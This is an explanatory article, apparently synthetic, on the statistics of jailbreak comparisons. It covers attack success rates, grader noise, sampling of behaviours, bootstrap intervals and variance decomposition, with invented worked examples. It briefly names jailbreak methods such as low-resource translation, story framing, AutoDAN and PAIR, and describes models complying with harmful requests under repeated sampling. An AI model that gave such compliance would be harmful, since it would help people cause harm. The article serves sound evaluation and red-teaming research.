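# Grader Noise and Behaviour Sampling in Confidence Intervals for Jailbreak Comparisons

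## What a jailbreak comparison measures and where chance enters

A jailbreak, or attack, is a method of rewriting a harmful request or adding text around it so that a language model complies where it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks translate the request into a language with little training data, some place it inside a science-fiction story, and some append a string of odd characters found by a search algorithm. Researchers compare jailbreaks to learn which weaknesses are worst and whether a defence works. They usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded.

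Suppose a paper reports success rates of 40% for attack A and 30% for attack B. How seriously to take the gap depends on how much it would change if someone repeated the study. That could mean grading the same model outputs again or trying both attacks on a new set of harmful requests. Each kind of repetition has its own confidence interval, and the two intervals can differ greatly in width.

### One comparison from start to finish

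To compare jailbreaks A and B on one model (the target model), a researcher first chooses *n* harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls these requests "behaviours" and contains 510 of them. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls them "forbidden prompts" and supplies 313. Many studies use far fewer.

She then applies both attacks to every behaviour, sends the resulting prompts to the target model and saves the responses. A grader, which many papers call a judge, scores each response against the original behaviour. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to grade or a second language model with written instructions. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the average over the *n* behaviours is the ASR. If A succeeds on 20 of 50 behaviours and B on 15, the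 ASRs are 40% and 30%, and the difference is 10 percentage points.

Both attacks faced the same behaviours, so she can also subtract one attack's score from the other's on each behaviour and average the 50 differences. The average is still 10 points, but the error bar is usually smaller because pairing removes the variation from behaviours that are easy or hard for both attacks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends the same pairing when two models answer the same questions.

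The 10-point difference is beyond dispute as a record of what happened on those 50 behaviours, but most papers draw broader conclusions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) draw a parallel with a clinical trial in which 65% of treated patients and 40% of the control group survive for three years. Calling the treatment superior is a claim about future patients, for which the enrolled patients are only evidence. Statisticians call the quantity a study tries to estimate its estimand. For a jailbreak comparison, the estimand might be the difference in ASR over all behaviours of a given kind, such as all requests for help with breaking into computer systems. It might also be much narrower, such as the average difference over endless regradings of the existing responses.

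### Where a repeat of the study could differ

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, trace noise to every stage of this pipeline: choosing the dataset, searching for attack prompts, generating responses and judging them.

One source of chance is the choice of behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of four AI companies, and several of them then wrote behaviours by hand with the summary as a guide. Another team with the same brief would have produced a different list. Miller accounts for this by treating the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This is a modelling assumption, since nobody actually makes such a draw, and it is less plausible when a list repeats itself. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 prompts of AdvBench,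 an older and popular test set. Near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, so these 24 carry much less information than 24 unrelated requests.

Chance can enter a jailbreak comparison through the attack itself. A fixed story template yields the same prompt every time, but some attacks search for a prompt using a process that involves chance. Several of the eight attacks compared in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) work this way. For example, AutoDAN generates prompts by crossover and random mutation, PAIR has a helper model revise the prompt over several rounds, and an attack called rewriting has the target model itself rephrase it. A second run of any of these could end with a different prompt for the same behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment, so they claim no statistical significance for their differences.

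Language models normally produce text by sampling each next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the sampling varies. The same prompt can therefore bring a refusal on one run and compliance on another. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, this response noise can make two evaluations of the same model differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Mazeika and colleagues avoid the problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, but a model can behave differently under greedy decoding than at its ordinary temperature. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to get smaller error bars.

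When the grader is a language model that samples its output, it may pass a borderline response once and fail it the next time. This variation in grades for the same response is called grader noise. Grading by matching against a list of refusal phrases has no grader noise, because the same response always gets the same result.

The choice of grader is a decision, unlike these sources of chance, and it can greatly change the results. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into low-resource languages as an attack, using 50 AdvBench requests on each of three models, for 150 cases in total. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave 144 successes (96.0%). A trained classifier gave 94, and a language model that followed the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues gave 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of eight under keyword matching and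 last under the language model. The researchers found part of the reason when they read the final responses from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of the 50, it had only translated the request back into English.

Regrading would not have uncovered any of this. Keyword matching returns 144 on every pass, so an interval built from repeated passes would have zero width and be far from 4. Such systematic grader error is a separate problem from noise. Graders also disagree partly because they encode different definitions of a successful jailbreak, a difference that *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out in its comparison of six common graders.

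Other settings are decisions in the same sense. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target model may generate can shift the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching measures used in earlier work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists hazard categories, how prompts are constructed and scoring rules as further reasons why success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Repeating a measurement with all these settings fixed gives no information about what would happen under other settings.

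### What counts as a success

Pass-or-fail (binary) scoring discards information about how useful a response was. Souly and colleagues instead use a graded score between 0 and 1. Their grader decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

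where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal thus scores 0 whatever its ratings. A response with ratings of 4 and 3 has rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5, and so scores 0.625. The average over behaviours is then a mean score, and "success rate" is a slightly loose name for it.

Some studies use a cut-off to turn a graded score back into a binary one, which changes how grader noise affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, so a response with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. If a second grading pass raises one of those ratings to 4, the graded score rises by only 0.125, but the binary score goes from 0 to 1. When a response is far from the cut-off, a one-point change in a rating leaves the binary score the same.

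The number of attempts matters even more. One-attempt ASR is the share of behaviours on which a single response succeeds. K-attempt ASR counts a behaviour as a success if *any* of up to K responses succeeds. If attempts on one behaviour are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts, although the individual attempts are no more effective. The formula does not fit attacks that learn from their failures, because their attempts are not independent. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, no request succeeded under any of their three graders. With 100 responses per request, the language-model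 grader found at least one success for half of the requests.

The two rates are different estimands, and published comparisons have mixed them. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues in which an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and a rival, GCG, had 0.31. The Generation Exploitation rate used the best of 392 responses per behaviour, while the GCG rate used only one response. An attack that succeeds on a behaviour in 1% of attempts would succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 0.98, so those figures don't show which method is stronger. Larger samples would estimate both quantities more precisely but would not make them comparable.

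A reader also can't convert one rate into the other by putting the overall ASR into the formula, because behaviours differ in difficulty. A model that always complies with 20 of 100 behaviours and never with the other 80 has an ASR of 20% whether each behaviour gets one attempt or 49. A model that complies with each behaviour one time in five also has an expected one-attempt ASR of 20%, but after 49 attempts at each it has almost certainly complied with all 100. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. They took 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the 49-attempt rate rose with temperature, as more prompts moved from practically no chance of success to a small one.

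### Standard error, confidence interval and bootstrap

Attack A succeeded on 20 of 50 behaviours, with one attempt each and binary scoring, so its estimated ASR is 0.40. The standard error is the standard deviation that this estimate would have over many repeats of the study, or roughly how far a typical repeat would land from the long-run average. For a simple proportion, the usual formula gives √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.069.

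A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The standard interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With only fifty behaviours, this gives a wide interval, from about 0.26 to 0.54.

The bootstrap gives nearly the same result by resampling. It draws 50 scores at random from the original 20 ones and 30 zeros, putting each score back before the next draw, and takes their average. Some scores are drawn more than once and others never, so the average usually differs a little from 0.40. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the averages estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them again runs from about 0.26 to 0.54. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, since the formula is enough. It is more useful when the sampling scheme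 or the estimate is complicated.

Each slip in the hat stands for one behaviour. Drawing slips imitates repeating the study with other behaviours of the same kind, and the interval is wide because behaviours differ. Now suppose the researcher regrades the same 50 responses ten more times with a language model and gets between 19 and 21 successes each time, so the ASR stays between 0.38 and 0.42. An error bar drawn from those passes would be far shorter than the bootstrap's, though both calculations would be correct.

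*Blind spots on western blots*, a review of how biology papers report their methods, contrasts measuring a protein in the brains of five mice with measuring it five times in the brain of one. Repeated measurements of one mouse provide information only about measurement error, so estimating variation between animals requires several mice. Biologists usually call distinct samples biological replicates and repeated measurements of the same sample technical replicates (Bell, 2016, *Replicates and repeats*). In a jailbreak comparison, regrading a saved response is a technical replicate, while testing a new behaviour is closer to a biological replicate.

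Readers need to know what was free to vary before they can interpret an error bar on a jailbreak comparison. The paper template for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, includes a compulsory checklist under which authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture and how they calculated them. Its examples are the split between training and test data, the initialisation of a model, the random drawing of some parameter and the overall run. They don't include grading passes, so the author of a jailbreak comparison has to adapt the list to cover behaviours, attack runs, responses and grading passes, and note which of these stayed fixed.

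## Statistical theory: what each interval estimates and which claim it supports

Suppose a researcher has tried attacks A and B on *n* behaviours, saved one response to each attacked behaviour and run the grader over all the saved responses *G* times. For behaviour *i* in grading pass *g*, let *d*(*i*, *g*) be A's score minus B's score. A simple model splits this paired difference into three parts:

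*d*(*i*, *g*) = *δ* + *b*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *g*).

The estimand is *δ*, the mean difference over all behaviours of the kind under study. The behaviour effect, *b*(*i*), is how far the difference on behaviour *i* lies from *δ*, and it stays the same across grading passes. Grader noise, *e*(*i*, *g*), changes with every pass and averages to zero over many passes.

The behaviour effect *b*(*i*) may reflect a real difference in how well A and B work on a given request, but it may also reflect whether the target model happened to comply when the researcher saved its response. Regrading cannot separate the two with only one saved response per attacked behaviour, so *b*(*i*) includes response noise. Consistent grader errors do not average out, so they also enter *δ* and *b*(*i*). This makes *δ* the mean difference as this particular grader scores it.

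### The variance of the average

The study's result is the average of all *nG* differences. According to the model, it equals *δ* plus the average of *n* behaviour effects plus the average of *nG* noise terms. Averaging *k* independent quantities of equal variance divides that variance by *k*, and the variances of independent terms add up. Therefore

variance of the average = behaviour variance / *n* + grader variance / (*nG*)

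= (behaviour variance + grader variance / *G*) / *n*.

"Grader variance" here means the variance of the noise in the difference, so it includes noise from grading both A's response and B's. If some responses are harder to grade than others, the formula still holds with the grader variance averaged over behaviours. Extra grading passes reduce only the grader term, while extra behaviours reduce both terms. Miller derives an expression of the same form for ordinary question-and-answer tests, with *K* sampled answers per question in place of *G* gradings.

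Regrading fixed responses leaves the behaviour effects unchanged. The passes differ only through grader noise, so they provide an estimate of only grader variance / (*nG*). To compute it, the researcher takes the variance of each behaviour's *G* differences around their own average (dividing by *G* − 1), averages these variances over behaviours and divides by *nG*.

The variation among the *G* overall results, one from each pass, estimates the same quantity but far less precisely than the question-by-question method. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of a 100-question test and found that estimates from the overall results had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question ones.

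For the behaviour interval, she first averages the *G* differences on each behaviour. Each average is the sum of *δ*, a behaviour effect and the mean of *G* noise terms. The variance of these averages across behaviours estimates behaviour variance + grader variance / *G*, and dividing by *n* gives the whole expression. The bootstrap gives the same answer by drawing behaviours with replacement and keeping each one's observed scores. Both methods already include independent grader noise, so a study that graded everything once can still compute a valid behaviour interval, although it cannot compute the grader-only one.

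Survey statisticians have long relied on this property. Large national surveys often select counties, then blocks within counties, then households within blocks. *Accounting for Multi-stage Sample Designs in Complex Sample Variance Estimation*, by West, explains that if the counties are drawn independently, an unbiased variance estimate needs only the estimated total for each county, however complicated the sampling within it. West checked this on data from 7,356 women in the US National Survey of Family Growth. The standard error for the share who had ever married was 0.0126 whether or not the calculation included the second stage. In a jailbreak comparison, behaviours correspond to counties, and responses and gradings correspond to the later stages.

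### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A study has 50 behaviours and five grading passes, and A's mean score is 0.08 above B's. The behaviour variance is 0.16 and the grader variance of the difference is 0.045.

With pass-or-fail scoring, a single pass might have roughly seven behaviours on which only A succeeds, three on which only B succeeds, and 40 on which the two attacks get the same result. The grader variance would be 0.045 if 9% of the responses were so borderline that the grader passed them half the time, and the other grades never changed.

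For the grader-only interval, the variance is 0.045 / 250 = 0.00018 and the standard error is 0.0134. The 95% interval is 0.08 ± 0.026, or 0.054 to 0.106, which excludes zero.

For the behaviour interval, the variance is (0.16 + 0.045/5) / 50 = 0.00338 and the standard error is 0.058. The interval is 0.08 ± 0.114, or −0.034 to 0.194, which includes zero.

So the same data give one interval that puts A clearly ahead and a wider one that leaves the order uncertain. The sign test gives a rough check on the wider interval. The attacks have different outcomes on ten behaviours, which split seven to three in A's favour. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Wang shows that the sign test and the bootstrap over questions give nearly the same answer when the number of disagreements is large.

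More grading hardly changes the wider interval. It would be ± 0.126 with one pass instead of five, and still ± 0.111 with infinitely many. But the grader-only interval shrinks towards zero width, so with enough passes any difference on the saved responses, however small, becomes "significant" by that interval.

The calculation assumes that the noise on one behaviour is independent of the noise on the others. *An Improved Procedure for Estimating the Components of Response Variance* (Biemer and Stokes, 1984) deals with a case where this assumption fails because an interviewer's systematic error affects everyone they interview. Such shared errors raise the variance of a survey's results, and the usual formulas then give standard errors that are too small.

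Something similar could happen in grading if a company updates its grading model between two passes, or if a human grader becomes stricter over an afternoon. Strictness that lowers both attacks' scores equally cancels in the paired difference. But a pass that is stricter on A's style of response shifts all the differences together, and resampling behaviours can't detect that. The shift adds its variance divided by *G* to the total, however many behaviours are tested. If such shifts had a standard deviation of 0.03 in the invented study, the correct interval would be ± 0.117 instead of ± 0.114. With 5,000 behaviours, they would account for more than four-fifths of the total variance.

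### When the grader-only interval is the right one

The grader-only interval is suited to judging whether the same grader would rank these saved responses the same way again. In the example, it almost certainly would. The interval is useful to someone who maintains a grading pipeline and wants to know whether a score changed because the response changed or because of random variation in grading. It is also useful when an organisation must decide about particular outputs, such as which of two saved sets to send for expert review.

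Even for this purpose, the graders have to score each response again every time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) scored the same responses three times with a panel of language models and at first found no grader noise, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier replies and 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. Without a log of each reply's identifier, a researcher would have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent.

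Regrading also helps in choosing *G*. Miller's advice on sampling several answers per question applies to grading passes too, so more passes stop being worthwhile once the grader's share of the variance is small compared with the variation between behaviours. In the invented study, five passes reduce the grader's share to 0.009, compared with 0.16 for behaviours.

Cost can be included too. If a new behaviour costs *c* times as much as one more grading of an existing pair of responses, the most precise design for a given budget has

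*G* = √(*c* × grader variance / behaviour variance).

With *c* = 16 this gives about two passes, so a researcher with money for five would do better to spend some of it on more behaviours. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends a small pilot study to estimate each variance. A researcher can then use these estimates to project the standard error of other designs before paying for one.

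### Claims about requests of this kind

Only the behaviour interval supports the broader claim that most jailbreak papers make, that A is better than B on requests of a certain kind. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Rerunning the test would always reproduce the two-question lead, but with another 100 questions each score could easily change by five, so the lead is no evidence that the second model is better in general. Likewise, a jailbreak study that uses greedy decoding and keyword matching would get the same result on every rerun, but this wouldn't show that the result holds for other requests.

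This mistake also appears outside jailbreak research. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on fewer than 100 tasks, for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

The behaviour interval also determines how large a study needs to be. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. With the invented variances, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.08 at the usual 5% significance level requires 208 behaviours, but the study had only 50.

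### Claims about this exact test set

The claim that A succeeds more often than B on exactly these behaviours is broader than a claim about the saved responses and narrower than a claim about requests of this kind. To test it, the researcher keeps the behaviours fixed but needs to collect and grade several new responses from the target model for each attacked behaviour, because the saved responses are only one sample of what the model might have produced.

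The behaviour variance of 0.16 combines response noise with variation in the true differences between behaviours. Suppose response noise accounts for 0.06 of it, a figure that is also invented. For a study with one response per attacked behaviour and five gradings of each response, the variance for the fixed test set is then (0.06 + 0.009) / 50, which gives an interval of 0.08 ± 0.073. This interval excludes zero, so the researcher could report that A beats B on these 50 behaviours, though not on similar requests in general.

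*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A chart in *New Report*, NIST's web page introducing the publication, compares language models on difficult science questions. Some pairs differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An author who doesn't state the target can therefore report an interval that is too wide or too narrow for the claim.

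Wang calls the variation between a model's answers to one question *prediction noise*, the variation from having this set of questions instead of an equally good one *data noise*, and the two together *total noise*. In a jailbreak comparison, prediction noise corresponds to response noise, and data noise corresponds to how much the true difference varies from one behaviour to another. Wang's data have no separate term for grader noise.

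With only a few responses per behaviour, each behaviour's average still contains response noise, so the variance of those averages overstates the data noise. Wang subtracts an estimate of the excess. In a test on 500 mathematics problems with five answers each, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not help because every question had the same bias. The same subtraction applies to grading noise. In the invented example, the behaviour averages have a variance of 0.169, and subtracting 0.045/5 gives the behaviour variance of 0.16.

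Across many tests with right and wrong answers, Wang found that prediction noise typically exceeded data noise when two models answered the same questions. When it does, averaging several answers per question makes a comparison much more sensitive. Whether the pattern holds for jailbreaks is an open question, since all of Wang's data come from such tests. Wang attributes the pattern to current models being similar and tending to find the same questions hard. Two attacks that exploit different weaknesses may well succeed on different requests, which would make data noise larger.

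The split between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller gives a theoretical case in which the total stays exactly the same. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling more answers per question reduces prediction noise but not the variance between questions, so greedy decoding is a poor way to make a jailbreak comparison more precise.

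### The objection that nobody drew the behaviours at random

A critic may object that the behaviour interval uses formulas for random samples, which do not apply because benchmark authors write their requests by hand. On this view, the only defensible claims are about the requests actually tested.

The usual reply is to describe a population and treat the behaviours as a sample from it. Chouldechova and colleagues build this into their definition of a threat model, which must specify a "goal distribution" over harmful prompts. The test set is a practical stand-in for that distribution. An author might define the population as one-sentence English requests for help with breaking into computer systems, all in breach of a named company's usage policy. The interval then indicates how far the result might change if someone wrote another 50 requests to the same description. Another team can test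 this claim by writing those requests and repeating the comparison.

The weakness of this reply is that describing a population does not make the sample random. Authors write down the requests that occur to them, and may favour blatant ones that every model refuses when asked directly. If they overlook a type of request on which B does better, the interval will be centred on the wrong value, and neither more resampling nor more behaviours from the same authors will correct this. When the population is loosely described, it is safer to read the behaviour interval as the minimum uncertainty, which would remain even if the selection had been fair.

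The objection loses most of its force in the common case where a researcher picks 50 behaviours at random from the 510 in HarmBench and makes a claim only about HarmBench, because she has drawn a random sample from a finite list. Following standard sampling theory, she multiplies the variation in true differences by 1 − 50/510, the share of the list left untested, and leaves the response and grader terms unchanged. With the invented variances, the interval becomes ± 0.111. If she tested all 510 behaviours, the factor would be zero and only response and grader noise would remain. A claim about a fixed test set is therefore the limiting case of a claim about a population, in which the study tests the whole population.

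Even if the behaviours are treated as fixed, a grader-only interval is too narrow because it omits variation in the target model's possible responses. In the example, including that variation makes the interval almost three times as wide as the one from regrading alone.

### Harm categories as strata or clusters

Many test sets divide behaviours into categories. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. How the categories should be handled depends on whether a new version of the study would keep them.

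If the designers chose the categories on purpose and would use the same ones again, the categories are strata. The researcher resamples behaviours within each category and keeps the number per category fixed. Differences between categories then no longer add to the uncertainty, so the interval is narrower. The claim applies to this mix of categories. For example, a test set with equal numbers of fraud and bioweapons requests supports a claim about an equal mix, whatever people ask for in practice. Each stratum needs at least two behaviours, because variation can't be estimated from one. West describes the usual remedy in surveys as merging similar strata, which makes the interval slightly too wide.

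If the categories are a sample of many that could have appeared, they are clusters, and the researcher must resample whole categories. Near-copies of a request, such as the 24 bomb-making prompts in AdvBench, also form a cluster and must be resampled together. The interval gets wider because the members of a cluster carry overlapping information.

The choice between treating behaviour categories as strata and treating them as clusters can change the interval's width more than anything done about the grader. Suppose the 50 invented behaviours fall into ten categories of five, and that 20% of the variance in the behaviour averages lies between categories. Treating the categories as strata gives 0.08 ± 0.102, ignoring them gives ± 0.114, and treating them as clusters gives ± 0.153. The last interval is still too narrow because there are only ten clusters. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26,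 the t value for ten observations, widens it to ± 0.176.

### Miller's paper and what came after it

Much of the current advice on error bars for language models goes back to Miller's 2024 paper, written at Anthropic. Miller brought together existing methods, such as clustered standard errors from the social sciences, in a short guide for people who test models. He recommended computing the standard error from question-level scores, clustering it when questions come in related groups, and using paired differences to compare models.

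The paper also found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Pairing reduces the variance by twice the covariance between the two models' expected scores, divided by *n*. In Miller's example with a correlation of 0.5 and no answer noise, this cuts the variance by one third. Jailbreak comparisons can use the same methods, with attacks in place of models. Miller's warning against treating repeated answers to one question as independent observations also applies to repeated grades.

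Some later work replaces these corrections with a full statistical model. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark as a hierarchy in which each prompt has its own probability of a correct answer, drawn from an unknown distribution of difficulty, and the model generates several answers to each prompt. Keller and colleagues fit generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. NIST reports narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages gave, using data from 22 language models.

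*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts Miller's variance corrections with HiBayES, a Bayesian method that models the nesting directly and shares information across related groups of questions. The gain from this sharing depends on extra assumptions, usually including one about how difficulty is distributed. A jailbreak test in which most behaviours never succeed and a few always do could violate that assumption. For a plain paired difference on one test set, Miller's formulas are easier to check and usually sufficient.

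The larger gap in Miller's framework is that it has no term for the grader. Messing adds terms for the grading model, the wording of the grading prompt, repeated calls and several of their interactions. Messing treats behaviours and prompt wordings as random, because a researcher wants to generalise beyond the ones she used, but treats grading models as fixed, because people normally choose them deliberately. Messing's interval still includes a term for the spread between graders, which makes it too wide for a claim about one fixed panel of graders.

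Anand focuses on the interaction between the system under test and the grader, meaning a grader's tendency to favour some systems over others. The variance from this interaction is divided by the number of graders, and adding questions does not reduce it. With one grader, more questions therefore only bring the result closer to that grader's opinion.

Jailbreak comparisons have the same problem when a grader favours one attack's style of response, as keyword matching did with translation into low-resource languages. Anand found a far smaller interaction when graders chose between two responses instead of scoring each on a scale, though they then favoured whichever response came first. The size of the interaction also depended on which grading models counted as candidates, so an author who wants to generalise across graders has to describe a population of graders as well as one of behaviours.

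## Statistical theory: combining the two sources of uncertainty

In the invented study of 50 behaviours and five grading passes, the difference of 0.08 has an interval of ± 0.026 from regrading alone and one of ± 0.114 from variation between behaviours. A researcher usually doesn't need to merge the two to cover every source of chance, because grader noise also makes the behaviour averages vary, so the wider interval already includes it. Merging them tends to produce an interval that is either far too narrow or too wide.

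### Three faulty combinations

The simplest mistake is to put all 250 paired differences (50 behaviours in each of five passes) into one list and apply the formula for independent observations. Each difference has a variance of 0.16 + 0.045 = 0.205, so the average appears to have a variance of 0.205 / 250 = 0.00082. This gives an interval of 0.08 ± 0.056, which excludes zero and makes A look clearly better. The correct variance is 0.00338, about four times as large.

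Dividing by 250 is right for grader noise, which is new in every grade, but wrong for the behaviour effects, because the study has only 50 of them and each is counted five times. Extra passes make the error worse. With 20 passes, the faulty interval shrinks to ± 0.028, while the correct one is still ± 0.112. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives an extreme example from a Netflix data set with 100 million ratings of 17,770 films. A bootstrap that treats those ratings as independent understates the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200. In the invented study, the corresponding factor is five, the number of passes.

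Inverse-variance weighting, a method from meta-analysis, is also the wrong way to combine the two variances. It weights independent estimates of the same quantity by the inverse of their variances, and the combined estimate has a variance of one over the sum of those inverses. With the two variances from the invented study, this is 1 / (1/0.00018 + 1/0.00338) = 0.00017, which gives 0.08 ± 0.026. Before rounding, this interval is slightly narrower than the grader-only interval, although it is supposed to cover both sources of uncertainty.

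Inverse-variance weighting works when each study has its own errors, which partly cancel in the weighted average. The invented study has only one estimate, and calculating a second error bar for it adds no evidence. The two variances also describe uncertainty about different things, one about the saved responses only and the other about all behaviours of the kind. The method fails most obviously when a study has very few behaviours. Even if the behaviour interval were ± 0.5, the combined interval would still be ± 0.026.

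The variance behind the behaviour interval, 0.00338, already includes grader noise, with 0.0032 coming from the behaviours and 0.00018 from the grader. Adding the grader-only variance to it would count the noise twice, giving 0.00338 + 0.00018 = 0.00356, or ± 0.117. The error is small here because grader noise makes up only about 5% of the variance.

The error from counting grader noise twice can be much larger. In a study with 50 behaviours, one grading pass, a behaviour variance of 0.04 and a grader variance of 0.16, the correct variance is (0.04 + 0.16) / 50 = 0.004, which gives an interval of ± 0.124. Adding grader noise again, as another 0.16 / 50, raises the variance to 0.0072 and the interval to ± 0.166, which is 34% too wide. A researcher could easily make this mistake after grading the whole study once and regrading a sample to measure the noise. In general, double counting multiplies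 the width by √(1 + *s*), where *s* is grader noise's share of the correct variance. Since *s* is at most 1, the interval can be at most 41% too wide.

### Bootstraps that resample twice

Double counting is harder to notice in a bootstrap. A two-level bootstrap draws 50 behaviours with replacement and then, for each one, draws five grades with replacement from its five observed grades. This seems to faithfully imitate a study in which both the behaviours and the grades could have differed.

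To see what goes wrong, consider the average that one drawn behaviour contributes. It varies, first of all, because the draw could have picked any of the 50 behaviours. Their observed averages have a variance of behaviour variance + grader variance / *G*, which is already the correct total. Redrawing the grades then adds more variation around each observed average. The observed grades of one behaviour have an expected variance of grader variance × (*G* − 1) / *G* around their own average, and taking the mean of *G* redrawn grades divides this by *G*. Therefore

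two-level variance = [behaviour variance + grader variance / *G* + grader variance × (*G* − 1) / *G*²] / *n*

= [behaviour variance + (2 − 1/*G*) × grader variance / *G*] / *n*.

With five passes, the grader component is 1.8 times its correct size, and with many passes it is nearly twice its correct size. The invented study's interval widens from ± 0.114 to ± 0.116. With a behaviour variance of 0.04 and a grader variance of 0.16, five passes would make the interval 16% too wide. With a single pass there is no error, because redrawing from a set of one grade always returns that grade.

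The remedy is the ordinary behaviour bootstrap, which keeps each behaviour's five observed grades together. The draws then vary only as much as the observed averages do, and the grader component has its proper size. (Any bootstrap of *n* behaviours also makes the variance too small by a factor of (*n* − 1) / *n*, which is 2% here.)

Drawing a single grade per behaviour is right when the paper's headline figure comes from one grading pass and the other four served only as a check. The bootstrap draws a behaviour and then picks one of its five grades at random. The second draw adds grader variance × (*G* − 1) / *G*, without the further division by *G*, so the total is (behaviour variance + grader variance) / *n*. This equals the variance of a one-pass result and gives an interval of ± 0.126 in the invented study. The bootstrap draws centre on the five-pass average, so the researcher should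 re-centre the interval on the one-pass difference she reports. If she reports the five-pass average instead, this interval is too wide.

This derivation agrees with the standard textbook advice, given by Davison and Hinkley (2013) in *Further Ideas*, a chapter of their 1997 book on the bootstrap that the publisher later put online. On a mailing list for users of the statistical software R, Robinson (2013), in *bootstrapping respecting subject level information*, summarised this advice as sampling the subjects but not within the subjects. Beath (2015), in *bootstraping a mixed-model (lme)*, cited the same passage and added that the choice makes no difference when the clusters are large. The extra term in the formula above likewise vanishes as *G* grows.

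Researchers who still want to resample at both levels can correct for the double counting. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, studied medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. They tried both methods that Davison and Hinkley describe, one that resamples whole groups and one that also resamples patients within them. Before applying the two-level method, they shrank the group averages towards the overall average and rescaled the deviations of individual patients.

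In the invented study, the same correction would multiply each behaviour average's distance from 0.08 by √(0.16/0.169), or about 0.97, and each grade's distance from its behaviour average by √(5/4), or about 1.12. The total variance is then correct, at 0.16 + 0.009 = 0.169. In Flynn and Peters' simulations, the corrected two-level method came closer to the intended coverage than keeping groups intact, which gives slightly narrow intervals when there are few groups. With 50 behaviours, keeping groups intact is simpler and usually good enough.

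### When the variances do add

A rule called the law of total variance shows when adding is legitimate. Applied to the average difference, it is

total variance = average variance with the behaviours and responses fixed + variance of the noise-free average as the behaviours change.

With behaviours and responses fixed, only the grades vary, and they contribute a variance of 0.045 / 250 = 0.00018. The noise-free average, meaning the average that endless regrading would give, has a variance of 0.16 / 50 = 0.0032 across sets of behaviours. The two variances add up to 0.00338, as before. A researcher can therefore add a grader term to a behaviour term, but only after subtracting the grader noise already included in the variance of her behaviour averages.

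For the study she has already run, this subtraction and addition are unnecessary because the behaviour interval gives the same answer directly. Separate terms are useful mainly for using a pilot study to predict the precision of a different design.

The subtraction can also produce a negative number when the data are noisy. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to share grading among several language models, follows the usual convention of setting negative estimates to zero. It did this to the response noise estimates for two of the five models it tested on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversation tasks. The paper notes that a zero means the variation was negligible compared with the remaining noise, not that there was none.

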